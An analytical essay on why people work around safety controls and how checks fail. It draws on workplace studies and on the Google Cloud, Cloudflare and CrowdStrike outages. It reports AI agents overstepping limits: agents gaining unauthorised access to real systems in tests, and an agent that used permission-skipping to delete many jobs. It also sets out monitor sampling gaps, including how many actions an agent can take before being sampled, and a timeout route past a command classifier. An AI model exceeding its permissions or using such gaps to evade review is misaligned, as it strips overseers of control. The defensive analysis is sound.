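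Anthropic's monitoring after the fact has uneven coverage. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document, one monitor scans all of the output from common agent tools when the model uses extended thinking. Another monitor, which also scans the prompts, covers 25% of the significant actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal tool use by models. If it samples actions independently at the lower rate, an agent has to take about 350 of them before the monitor is more likely than not to have covered at least one. A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to read.

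An accident at Anthropic exposed a gap in both kinds of protection. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent launched others with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered the employee's agents, so Anthropic discovered the deletion only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The employee may not have decided to take a risk that day, because the bypass came from instructions that nobody had revisited. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked it.

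In another, much longer bypass, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers without the classifiers that block dangerous biological information. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. These classifiers check a model's answers, not an agent's actions, but the case shows how a bypass can hide the evidence needed to notice it. A later review of the saved conversations found no worrying misuse.

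Alerts also work only if people take them seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flaws in the simulated tasks used to train its models, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have, even though the reviewers worked for a company that specialises in these risks. Anthropic is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning.

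Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) independently assesses the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

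Anthropic moved towards blocking some agent actions after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external tests in 2026. Before then, it generally reviewed a sample of test records afterwards and monitored only some high-risk tests live. It paused its cyber tests and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

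## Workplace studies of people working around controls

Usage records show that many developers write broad allow-rules or use bypass mode, but the records seldom show why. Researchers have asked people in offices, hospitals and factories why they work around older controls, and some have also watched them work. The reasons are similar in each place: the control does not fit the job, takes too long, or is usually wrong, and managers who care about output tolerate the workaround.

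### Home-made substitutes

People who work around a control often try to replace it with their own. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company and used the term "shadow security" for the substitutes that security-conscious staff build, usually without the security department's knowledge, when they think they cannot follow the official policy. One employee without an encrypted USB stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Thirty-seven employees wrote down passwords they rarely used and took some care to protect the paper.

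All 118 employees knew they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But deleting a file from a USB stick does not stop someone from recovering it, so the employee with the ordinary stick was running a risk they thought they had dealt with. The paper draws on the same research as the 2013 study by Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, so it adds detail to their findings but does not independently confirm them.

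The engineer at Nuro who built a private system for approving an agent's actions did something similar. A substitute like that may work well, but if the company doesn't know about it, nobody will test it for gaps.

Other workarounds satisfy the control while removing its protection. In many hospitals, a nurse scans a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these scanners at five American hospitals and found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Staff skipped a step in seven of the workarounds, did the steps in the wrong order in one, and did something the rules didn't allow in the other seven.

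Some hospital staff made spare copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them to carts, doorjambs and supply cupboards, or wore them on belt rings. A nurse who scans a copy gets a correct match without confirming that the right patient is in the bed. The hospital's records then look better than they would if the nurse had openly overridden the scan. Similarly, if a developer wrote a script to answer "yes" to every permission prompt, the records would look as if a person had approved each action, whereas they would show the use of bypass mode.

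### Controls that do not fit the job

Factory machines often have guards that stop the machine when opened. Workers can defeat a guard by removing it or by fooling the switch that detects whether it is closed. According to HVBG's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), German accident insurers had long suspected from accident investigations that this was common, but they had no reliable estimate of how often it happened and no clear idea why. Their study found that workers had defeated about 37% of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports that the problem was also widespread on newer machines, and that machines often offered no safe way to do setup work or find a fault. DGUV (2006), describing the same project, reports that workers sometimes had to bypass a device to do any maintenance.

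The insurers returned to the subject between 2020 and 2022 with a survey of 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks for which people most often defeat guards, 52% named setup and 51% named repair. All three tasks may require the worker to watch the machine moving, which a closed guard prevents.

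The type of guard also mattered. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in. DGUV attributes the difference to light barriers getting in the way less. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a summary of a two-year British study of computer-controlled machine tools, similarly reports that poor machine design was a major influence and that operators often found the guards impractical.

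It is hard to tell whether the problem has shrunk since 2006. Respondents to the later survey estimated that 27% of machines had a defeated guard, and 57% thought the practice had declined over the previous decade. But the first study covered metalworking, where guards are a particular nuisance, and the later survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was still about 40%. Even a comparison within the same industry is rough, because the first study counted devices rather than machines.

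Machine guards are a useful test of the break-even rule because workers who reach into a machine bear much of the harm themselves, yet they still bypass the guards. Making developers pay for more of the damage their agents do should encourage them to keep checks on, but it may achieve little where a check makes the job impossible.

In the barcode study, many of the scanning problems came from ordinary hospital supplies. Some patients' wristbands were chewed, soaked or missing. The pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. During one month at four of the hospitals, nurses gave a classifiable reason for 6,035 overrides of the patient scan, and in 3,631 of them the patient had no readable wristband.

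Of the 118 office workers, 53 said security measures had blocked their main task. One was waiting for documents that the company's filter had blocked. Another had learned from colleagues to ask senders to change a file's extension to get it past the filter. An agent's sandbox can cause the same trouble if it has no network access and the task starts by downloading a software library. The developer may then turn off the whole sandbox for that one download.

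The danger depends heavily on how long the bypass lasts. DGUV's respondents reported that on 17% of machines, workers defeated a guard for a particular task and then restored it. On 10%, the guard stayed defeated, which also endangered people who didn't know about it. The employee whose agent deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, after following old instructions, may also have been unaware of a bypass.

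### Slow controls, and the reasons people give

Even a control that fits the job may take too long. Forty-seven of the office workers said following the security rules slowed them down, and 38 said slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solution. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. One new team member got access about four months after joining, when he was about to leave. Nineteen workers said they behaved securely because the secure way was easy or came with some other change, such as a move to shared desks where there was nowhere to leave papers out.

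Slowness was harder to see in the hospitals' records. Koppel and colleagues linked slow or awkward scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. For example, some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and could not see alerts on the screen. But of the 31,772 medication overrides from one month that the researchers could classify, nurses attributed only 35 to scanning being slower or harder than another method. They attributed 24,620, or 77%, to a barcode that would not scan, without saying what was wrong with it.

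Many of those barcodes probably were faulty. But "would not scan" is also an easy reason to enter after one quick attempt, or none, and few people will tell their employer in writing that they skipped a safety check to save time. Researchers who relied on the override log alone would have concluded that the hospitals needed better barcodes. They would have missed the carts in the corridor and the use of spare wristbands, which triggered no override.

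Observation has weaknesses too. The nurses knew someone was watching, and Koppel and colleagues expected this to make them follow the rules more closely. Staff may also have come to see some workarounds as good practice, in which case neither they nor the observers would have reported them. The researchers combined observation, interviews, meetings, a formal analysis of possible failures and the override log because each method revealed only some of the workarounds. Even together, these methods could not show how often each workaround happened or which ones hurt patients.

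The 47 people who complained about delays in the office interviews happened to bring them up, so the true number could be much higher. The participants were volunteers who answered an item in a company newsletter, and the interviewers asked about security policies without encouraging anyone to confess to breaking them. DGUV's percentages are estimates by safety staff, and may be too low because workers have good reason to hide a bypassed guard from them. They may also be too high, because people who have seen a lot of tampering may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

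Interviews are good for identifying reasons people work around controls and how they justify doing so. They are much weaker evidence of how many workarounds would stop if the cause were removed. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the scanners and hospital policy reduced several workarounds, which is encouraging, but they had no comparison group.

Researchers studying AI agents could avoid some of these difficulties because an agent's log can record every command. They could compare the reason a developer gives for using bypass mode with the log of what the agent was doing at the time.

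### Controls that are usually wrong

Doctors can usually override drug-interaction warnings, and they do so most of the time. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90% and found that the rate was high even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, about the same share as in some studies from two decades earlier.

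These figures resemble the approval rates for agents' permission prompts, and they have the same limitation, because an override can be the right decision. Medical researchers have gone further than browser makers could by having pharmacists or doctors read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) collected 23 studies of overrides. One of them, of outpatient care, shows how little the override rate can reveal:

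| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates might decide to remove both.

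It is hard to judge whether an override was appropriate. Two reviewers on the same study usually agreed, but different studies used different criteria. In two studies of drug-interaction alerts in intensive care, from about the same time, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of overrides appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to more than 90%. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients. The doctors' explanations for overriding alerts help little. One of the most common, "will monitor", could describe a careful plan or simply be the quickest way to close the window.

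In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which researchers often blame for high override rates. They argue that doctors who were simply tired of alerts would override every type at similar rates. If the rates differ by type, doctors may be reading the alerts and misjudging some of them, in which case explaining the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts. To identify fatigue, they recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a measured starting point. By that standard, the rise in Claude Code's approval rate would not count as evidence of fatigue.

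Interviews suggest that alert fatigue is several different problems. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described failing to notice alerts, some dismissing them by a mental shortcut, and others putting too much effort into working out what an alert meant. The doctors associated the first two mainly with missed information and the third with lost time and frustration. Time of day and type of shift also made a difference, as the idea of a compliance budget would predict.

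### Google's ceiling on useless warnings

Static analysis tools, which examine code for likely mistakes without running it, are much closer to the checks on a coding agent. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three failed attempts to get the company's engineers to use one called FindBugs. Google first put the warnings on a separate web page, which few engineers visited. Then it filed the important ones as bug reports. In a week-long campaign in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings, filed reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%. Many were real bugs that weren't worth fixing. Finally, Google showed engineers the warnings during code review, where useless ones made them lose confidence in the tool.

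Google then began counting a warning as a mistake by the tool, or an "effective false positive", if the developer saw it and took no positive action. A correct warning that the developer doesn't understand can count against the tool under this definition, while a wrong one that prompts the developer to tidy up the code does not. About once a week, someone complained about one accurate warning, sure that it was wrong. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message.

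Google allows no effective false positives from a check that stops code from compiling, and fewer than 10% from a check that only adds a comment during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment. If a check gets too many "Not useful" clicks relative to "Please fix" clicks, the team disables it until its authors improve it. Google has done this several times but has rarely had to remove a check permanently. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the 10% figure was at first somewhat arbitrary, but that it seems to suit developers and matches the limits for similar systems at other companies.

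A book chapter by Google puts the overall rate at just under 5%, which matches the daily clicks of about 250 for "Not useful" and more than 5,000 for "Please fix". But clicks probably miss many effective false positives, because developers who ignore a warning often don't bother to complain about it. The rate under Google's own definition could be considerably higher.

Google also found that letting people silence warnings hid the reasons they disliked them. Engineers used to be able to hide the results of individual checkers. When Google removed the option, it immediately received complaints and discovered that one checker had been examining files in a language it wasn't designed for. Another was so rarely useful that Google switched it off for everyone. Allow-rules for agents can hide problems in the same way. A developer who exempts every Python command after one annoying prompt doesn't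 tell the vendor what was wrong with that prompt.

Google's limit is a share of warnings, while Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that its classifier blocks, so the two figures are not comparable. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 83% of the classifier's blocks fall on harmless actions. To reduce that to 10% without missing more dangerous actions, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 11,000, instead of one in 250. However, an agent that finds another way after a wrong block may never interrupt its user. In OpenAI's illustrative count, only three of seven denials reached a person, and those are the ones that could frustrate a developer.

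Drug-interaction alerts would fail Google's test badly, but turning them off could do more harm than turning off code warnings. Google can usually fix a bug in a live service easily by releasing a new version. An overlooked drug interaction can injure a patient, though blocking the prescription can also be dangerous, as the Philadelphia trial of a hard stop found. Agents do some work where mistakes are easy to fix and some where they can cause serious harm. A 10% limit might make sense for warnings about untidy code, but a check on deleting a production database may be worth keeping even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

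Google teams with specialised checks that were never wrong often asked for those checks to block faulty code instead of just commenting on it. Programmers evidently don't object to every hard block, though these teams had chosen the checks themselves.

### Managers who know about the workaround

Many workarounds are hidden only from the people responsible for safety. In DGUV's survey, 51% of respondents said a superior had known about a defeated guard at a company where they worked or advised, and only 17% could definitely say that none had. Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed barcode workarounds and that the scanners' manufacturers knew about many of them.

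In the office interviews, Kirlappos and colleagues found that line managers saw workarounds as a way to limit the damage security did to productivity, which helps explain why managers go along with them. These managers also had a good deal of influence. Fifty-seven employees said they made sense of security rules by talking to their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers decided who could see which data. The three managers in the study had received no security training. Eight employees said that when they reported a security problem, nobody seemed to take notice.

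Companies where managers tolerated tampering had more of it. Respondents at these companies estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated guard, compared with 23% at other companies. For guards left permanently defeated, the figures were 11% and 6%. At the tolerant companies, 37% of respondents reported that a defeated guard had caused an accident, compared with 18% at the others.

DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence", but the figures can't prove it. DGUV asked whether a superior had known about a defeated guard, and a superior can know about tampering without approving of it. Managers are also more likely to find out about tampering where it is common or has already injured somebody, so some of the effect may run from tampering to awareness. Small firms were more tolerant than large ones and had more defeated machines, but if medium-sized firms fell in between, company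 size would explain only one or two points of the ten-point gap.

Manufacturers sometimes set the example for defeating guards. About 21% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat one while installing or servicing a machine. A few said the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a device for bypassing the guard's switch.

Leaders of software teams have similar reasons to ignore workarounds. A leader whose developers finish more work in bypass mode gets credit for the extra output, while the security department has to worry about the risk. Anthropic's usage figures do not show how many developers who use bypass mode have managers who know about it.

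## Outage postmortems: when the check itself stops the service

A broken check on a shared computer service can block every customer at once, whereas a factory worker who defeats a machine guard affects one machine. The company that runs the service has to restore it while customers wait. Many companies then publish a postmortem, a report on what failed, how engineers fixed it and what will change. In the break-even example, a broken check that blocks everything costs 80 times what it saves, so these companies have strong reasons to loosen their checks afterwards. Google and Cloudflare promised to make some of their checks fail open. They and the security company CrowdStrike also adopted remedies that keep more of the protection.

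### A quota check stops Google Cloud

Google Cloud's Service Control software checks requests from customers' programs against policies such as quotas, which limit how much of a computing service each customer may use. This check failed around the world on 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted on a status page (*Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025).

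Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control on 29 May. Engineers released the code region by region without trouble because the faulty part would run only after a certain policy change. That change arrived on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, with some fields left blank by mistake, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again, and customers' requests returned errors.

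The new code included a "red-button", a switch for turning off that part of the check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a copy of Google's preliminary account, says Google "bypassed the offending quota check".

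ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify, MailChimp and Cloudflare among the companies affected. Ventrata had trouble taking online orders and payments. The outage also took down the system Google uses to announce outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late.

Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when one check breaks. It also promised to copy global data in stages, keep new code in critical programs off by default, and make restarting programs wait for random, increasingly long intervals before retrying.

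Failing open makes sense for a quota, because a customer who exceeds one for 40 minutes gets some extra computing, while refusing every request stops many businesses. But according to Ventrata's copy of the report, the system that includes Service Control also checks that requests are authorised, and Google doesn't specify which checks will fail open. If an identity check failed open, a stranger might be able to read a customer's files.

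### A bot filter and a kill switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One filter gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. The model that produces the score reads a file listing "features", the traits of a request to consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

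According to Cloudflare's (2025) postmortem, a change to database permissions on 18 November 2025 caused the query that builds the feature file for the company's filter to return duplicate entries. The filter normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles traffic, crashed when it loaded the file. People trying to visit customers' websites saw error pages.

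An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors, but engineers needed about two hours to identify the file as the trigger. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so good files alternated with bad ones and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team suspected an attack. Once the engineers knew the cause, they stopped producing new files and restored an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06, ending Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

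The same fault affected products differently. Access, which controls who can log in to customers' internal applications, failed closed, so most people who tried to log in couldn't, though anyone already logged in could carry on. The email filter lost a source of data on senders' reputations but kept delivering mail, so it partly failed open and caught less spam.

The older version of the proxy kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero, which Cloudflare treats as a sign of a bot. Customers whose rules blocked bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. A check can keep running and still not fail open, because the result depends on how the rules that use its default value treat it.

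The second outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare tried to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company's firewall could hold 128 kilobytes of a request in memory for inspection, and engineers began raising the limit to one megabyte. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. They were releasing the new limit gradually, but they turned off the tool through a system that reaches the whole network within seconds.

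Cloudflare's engineers made the change with a kill switch, which disables misbehaving firewall rules. They had used it several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch skipped the rule as intended, but later code tried to read the skipped rule's missing results and returned an error instead of the web page. The bug had been in the older proxy for years. It stopped websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, until engineers undid the change 25 minutes later.

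Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, reports that in both outages the company's own security systems slowed the repair by keeping engineers from tools they needed. Customers had a similar problem in November, when Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, was down. The login page for Cloudflare's control panel used Turnstile, so customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token for their programs couldn't change their settings.

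Some customers found other ways around Cloudflare during the November outage. The day after, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had improvised: who had approved the emergency routing changes, whether staff had moved work to personal devices, and whether the changes were "now permanent workarounds". A website that routes its traffic around Cloudflare works again but loses its firewall and bot filter. The list doesn't show how many companies did this or forgot to switch back, but the danger is the same as when a developer turns on bypass mode during an outage and leaves it on.

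### A security update crashes Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors companies' computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it stop malware that starts before other programs do, but it also means a mistake can crash the whole machine.

Falcon's detection rules arrive in small files that CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that used these rules supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says nobody noticed because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in the tests and the first releases, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On 19 July a new rule set a specific condition for that field, and Falcon read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.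 The program that checked the rule before its release missed the error because it, too, was written to expect 21 values.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Machines that came online after that were safe. To fix a machine that had already crashed, someone had to start it in safe mode and delete the file, GeekWire reported. The usual estimate of 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again after ten days.

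CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a safeguard against reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines and pausing to check for problems before moving to a larger one. It gave customers control over when and where they receive new rules.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can set separate update schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or pin machines to one version of the rules. Falcon can also detect repeated crashes and automatically put a machine into safe mode, which should avoid much of the repair by hand.

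### Careful with code, careless with data

| Outage | What set it off | Reach | Time to recover | What restored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy | All regions | Recovery began within 40 minutes; up to 2 h 40 min in one region | Switching off part of the check |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file for the bot filter | Most core traffic | About 3 hours for most traffic | Returning to an earlier file |
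| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Kill switch applied to a new kind of rule | 28% of web traffic | 25 minutes | Undoing the change |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New detection rule | 8.5 million devices | About 10 days for 99% of installations | Deleting the file from each machine |

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released new code in stages. CrowdStrike tried new versions of Falcon on its own computers and then on early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Google released its code region by region, and Cloudflare started with its employees' traffic. But all three sent out the data that controlled the code much faster, and in each outage that data triggered a fault that the staged releases had not exposed.

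Cloudflare and CrowdStrike made changes quickly to keep up with attackers, and Google did so that a customer's quota would be the same everywhere. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes to the whole network are "rarely necessary".

A company that runs AI agents can make the same mistake if it tests a new version of an agent for a week but sends a new list of forbidden commands to every developer at once. One badly written rule could stop all their agents, and the developers would have good reason to turn the whole check off.

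None of these outages came from a deliberate decision to fail closed. At Google and Cloudflare, programmers hadn't provided for a missing or oversized value, so the program handling the request stopped with an error. Falcon crashed Windows through a fault, not by blocking anything. In its December postmortem, Cloudflare called its own behaviour "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". Promises to make such software fail open are therefore weak evidence of what companies do with a check they deliberately designed to fail closed. They are better evidence of how quickly companies think of failing open when customers are angry about an outage.

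### Code Orange: Fail Small

Cloudflare called its response to the two outages "Code Orange: Fail Small" and put it ahead of all other work. The company planned to release configuration changes gradually, decide in advance how each system should fail, and give engineers faster access to their tools in an emergency.

Cloudflare identified two places where better handling would probably have spared customers the November outage. The bot filter could have rejected the faulty file and used sensible default values. If the filter had crashed anyway, the proxy could have let traffic through with a "passable classification" instead of dropping it.

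In its December postmortem, Cloudflare promised "fail-open" error handling for its critical systems. The policy had become more careful by 1 May 2026, when Cloudflare declared the programme complete, a month after its own deadline. A system now falls back on the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare (2026) calls failing stale. If that is impossible, the system fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare has decided in that particular case that it is better to serve traffic "with reduced functionality" or not at all. Cloudflare chose to have the bot filter fail open if the old file is also missing.

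By May, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes in stages through a new system called Snapstone, which monitors for problems and automatically reverses bad changes. The company had also started dividing services into independent copies for different groups of customers. In Workers, its service for running customers' programs, changes reach free customers first and the most critical groups last. Cloudflare was still extending this arrangement to other systems.

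Cloudflare also built backup emergency routes into 18 key services and opened them to more staff. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and with few tools. More than 200 people practised using the new routes in a drill on 7 April. These routes should shorten the next outage, but also give anyone who steals an engineer's account more ways in, and Cloudflare's announcement includes no estimate of that risk.

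Cloudflare also turned the lessons into coding rules. AI reviewers flag code that breaks the rules, and that code then needs extra manual review. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both faults before release. That is plausible because both programming errors are now well understood, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar errors the rules will catch.

Cloudflare's Code Orange programme caused at least one outage itself. On 20 February 2026, part of the company's network failed because of a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses. Staff had done this by hand, and Cloudflare automated it because the manual process was risky (Cloudflare, 2026).

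### Which remedies keep the protection?

| Remedy | Protection while the fault lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | None from the broken check | Attackers may learn to break the check |
| Return to the last good configuration | Nearly all of it | Misses the newest threats, and may not help if the code is at fault |
| Release in stages | Unchanged for users the release has not reached | Delays new protection for most users |
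| Limit how far a fault can spread | Unchanged outside the affected group | Some group has to go first |
| Switch off one component | Other checks keep working | People may forget to switch it back on |

Returning to the last good configuration loses the least value. In the break-even example, a working classifier is worth about $0.13 per action after subtracting the cost of its mistakes. An older version that catches 75% of dangerous actions instead of 83%, with the same false positive rate, would still be worth about $0.11. Failing open gives up the whole $0.13, and failing closed loses nearly $20.

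Reverting to the previous configuration would probably have been enough in all four outages, because each company had a configuration that had been working moments earlier. Cloudflare's engineers restored service this way in both of its outages. Google's Service Control could have rejected a policy with blank fields and kept the previous one. Falcon could have gone back to the previous file after a crash, if it had been able to recognise that it had crashed.

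Reverting to an older set of rules doesn't help when an AI classifier's server stops answering, because the rules are on the same server. The closest equivalent is a second classifier on separate machines, which costs money to keep ready. A developer can also approve a few of an agent's urgent actions by hand, which nobody could do for the requests passing through Cloudflare.

Releasing changes in stages can make an outage much smaller. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Short stages can catch this kind of fault, since Cloudflare's automatic alerts came within three minutes in both outages. But the stages have to run the part that can fail. Google's new code was in place for two weeks without showing the fault, because the policy that would crash it did not yet exist.

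Staged rollouts are worse at catching a check that has stopped protecting anyone than one that disrupts service. CrowdStrike lists crashes, a jump in false positives and poor performance as the failures that staging should contain. A rule that silently misses attacks causes none of these, so it could pass every stage and reach all customers. An operator who tests a new agent classifier this way would have to plant some dangerous commands at each stage to see whether the classifier still stops them.

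Dividing customers into groups keeps protection in place for everyone outside the group with the fault. It also means choosing who takes the risk. Cloudflare's free customers now encounter new faults first, which protects paying customers. A company could similarly try new rules for agents first on teams whose agents can't reach live systems.

Switching off one component gives up some protection, but much less than switching off everything. Google's red button disabled only the new quota policy code. Cloudflare's kill switch was also narrow, but it triggered the December outage because nobody had tried it on that type of rule. Companies need to test these switches before an emergency, including how they affect code that depends on the disabled part's output.

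Failing open can cause problems even without an attacker. In July 2025, Google staff disconnected the wrong network switch during a planned hardware replacement in a data centre on the US east coast. The network failed open and kept working at first, but later became congested, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's report. Some services had errors and delays for almost two hours.

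The larger danger is an attacker who causes the failure on purpose. If a certain input crashes a check that fails open, an attacker can use that input to bypass the check. Agents are especially exposed because the classifier has to read commands that the agent may have written after reading a malicious web page. A command long or strange enough to make the classifier time out would then run unreviewed.

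Letting customers choose when to install updates gives the decision to someone who may know the risks better. A hospital can reasonably wait to update its critical machines until the update has run elsewhere for a day. Pinning machines to one version is riskier because a company may forget the pin, as it might forget an allow-rule, and keep losing protection as attackers find new methods.

### Do the reports count the cost of failing open?

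Google promises twice in its report that its software will fail open, but doesn't discuss what a broken check might let through. That risk may have seemed too obvious to mention for quotas, but the promise covers all of Service Control's checks. The report also doesn't mention failing stale, which means continuing to use the last good policy, although a damaged policy caused the outage.

In its *Code Orange* plan, Cloudflare estimates that using default values in November would, "at worst", have lost the bot filter's latest adjustments. The December postmortem acknowledges that customers may disagree about whether a service should fail open or closed, and says some services would likely let them choose. The May announcement doesn't mention that option.

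It also does not estimate how much harm bots might do while the filter is down. Cloudflare calls failing open "a much better outcome than downtime", which is probably right for a news site. A shop that uses the filter to block bots trying stolen passwords might prefer half an hour offline. Under the break-even rule, Cloudflare can see the cost of lost traffic, but much of the cost of an attack falls on its customers and their users.

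In its anniversary post, CrowdStrike presents delayed and pinned updates as greater control for customers, but it doesn't discuss attacks that a newer rule would have caught or explain how much protection a machine keeps in safe mode. It does consider security elsewhere in the post, arguing that moving Falcon out of the Windows kernel must not make it less effective.

### Failures that nobody writes up

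Companies write postmortems after failures that customers notice, and customers notice a blocked website much sooner than a filter that has stopped filtering. Cloudflare's November report, for example, has thousands of words on the traffic that didn't get through and two sentences on the email filter, including the phrase "no critical customer impact observed". Harm from a weakened filter is also harder to observe, because the filter is what would normally have detected the bad messages.

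The December outage is another example. Cloudflare's firewall could originally hold only the first 128 kilobytes of a request for inspection, so an attack placed later in the request could presumably get past it. Cloudflare raised the limit because of the React flaw. The old limit had blocked nobody, and the postmortem mentions it only as background to the 25 minutes of errors.

Failures that cause no visible errors can last far longer than outages. Cloudflare's alerts went off three minutes after customers began seeing errors, while Anthropic's bypass of its biological-weapons classifiers for contractors lasted about eleven months. The bypass became public through a risk report, and a search of outage postmortems wouldn't have found it.

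A reader who learned about checks only from postmortems would overestimate how often they fail by blocking too much. The proposed remedies are biased in the same way, because engineers who have just spent three hours restoring a service look for changes that would have kept it running, and failing open nearly always would have. The incident timeline doesn't include the attacks that the check stopped in the previous year.

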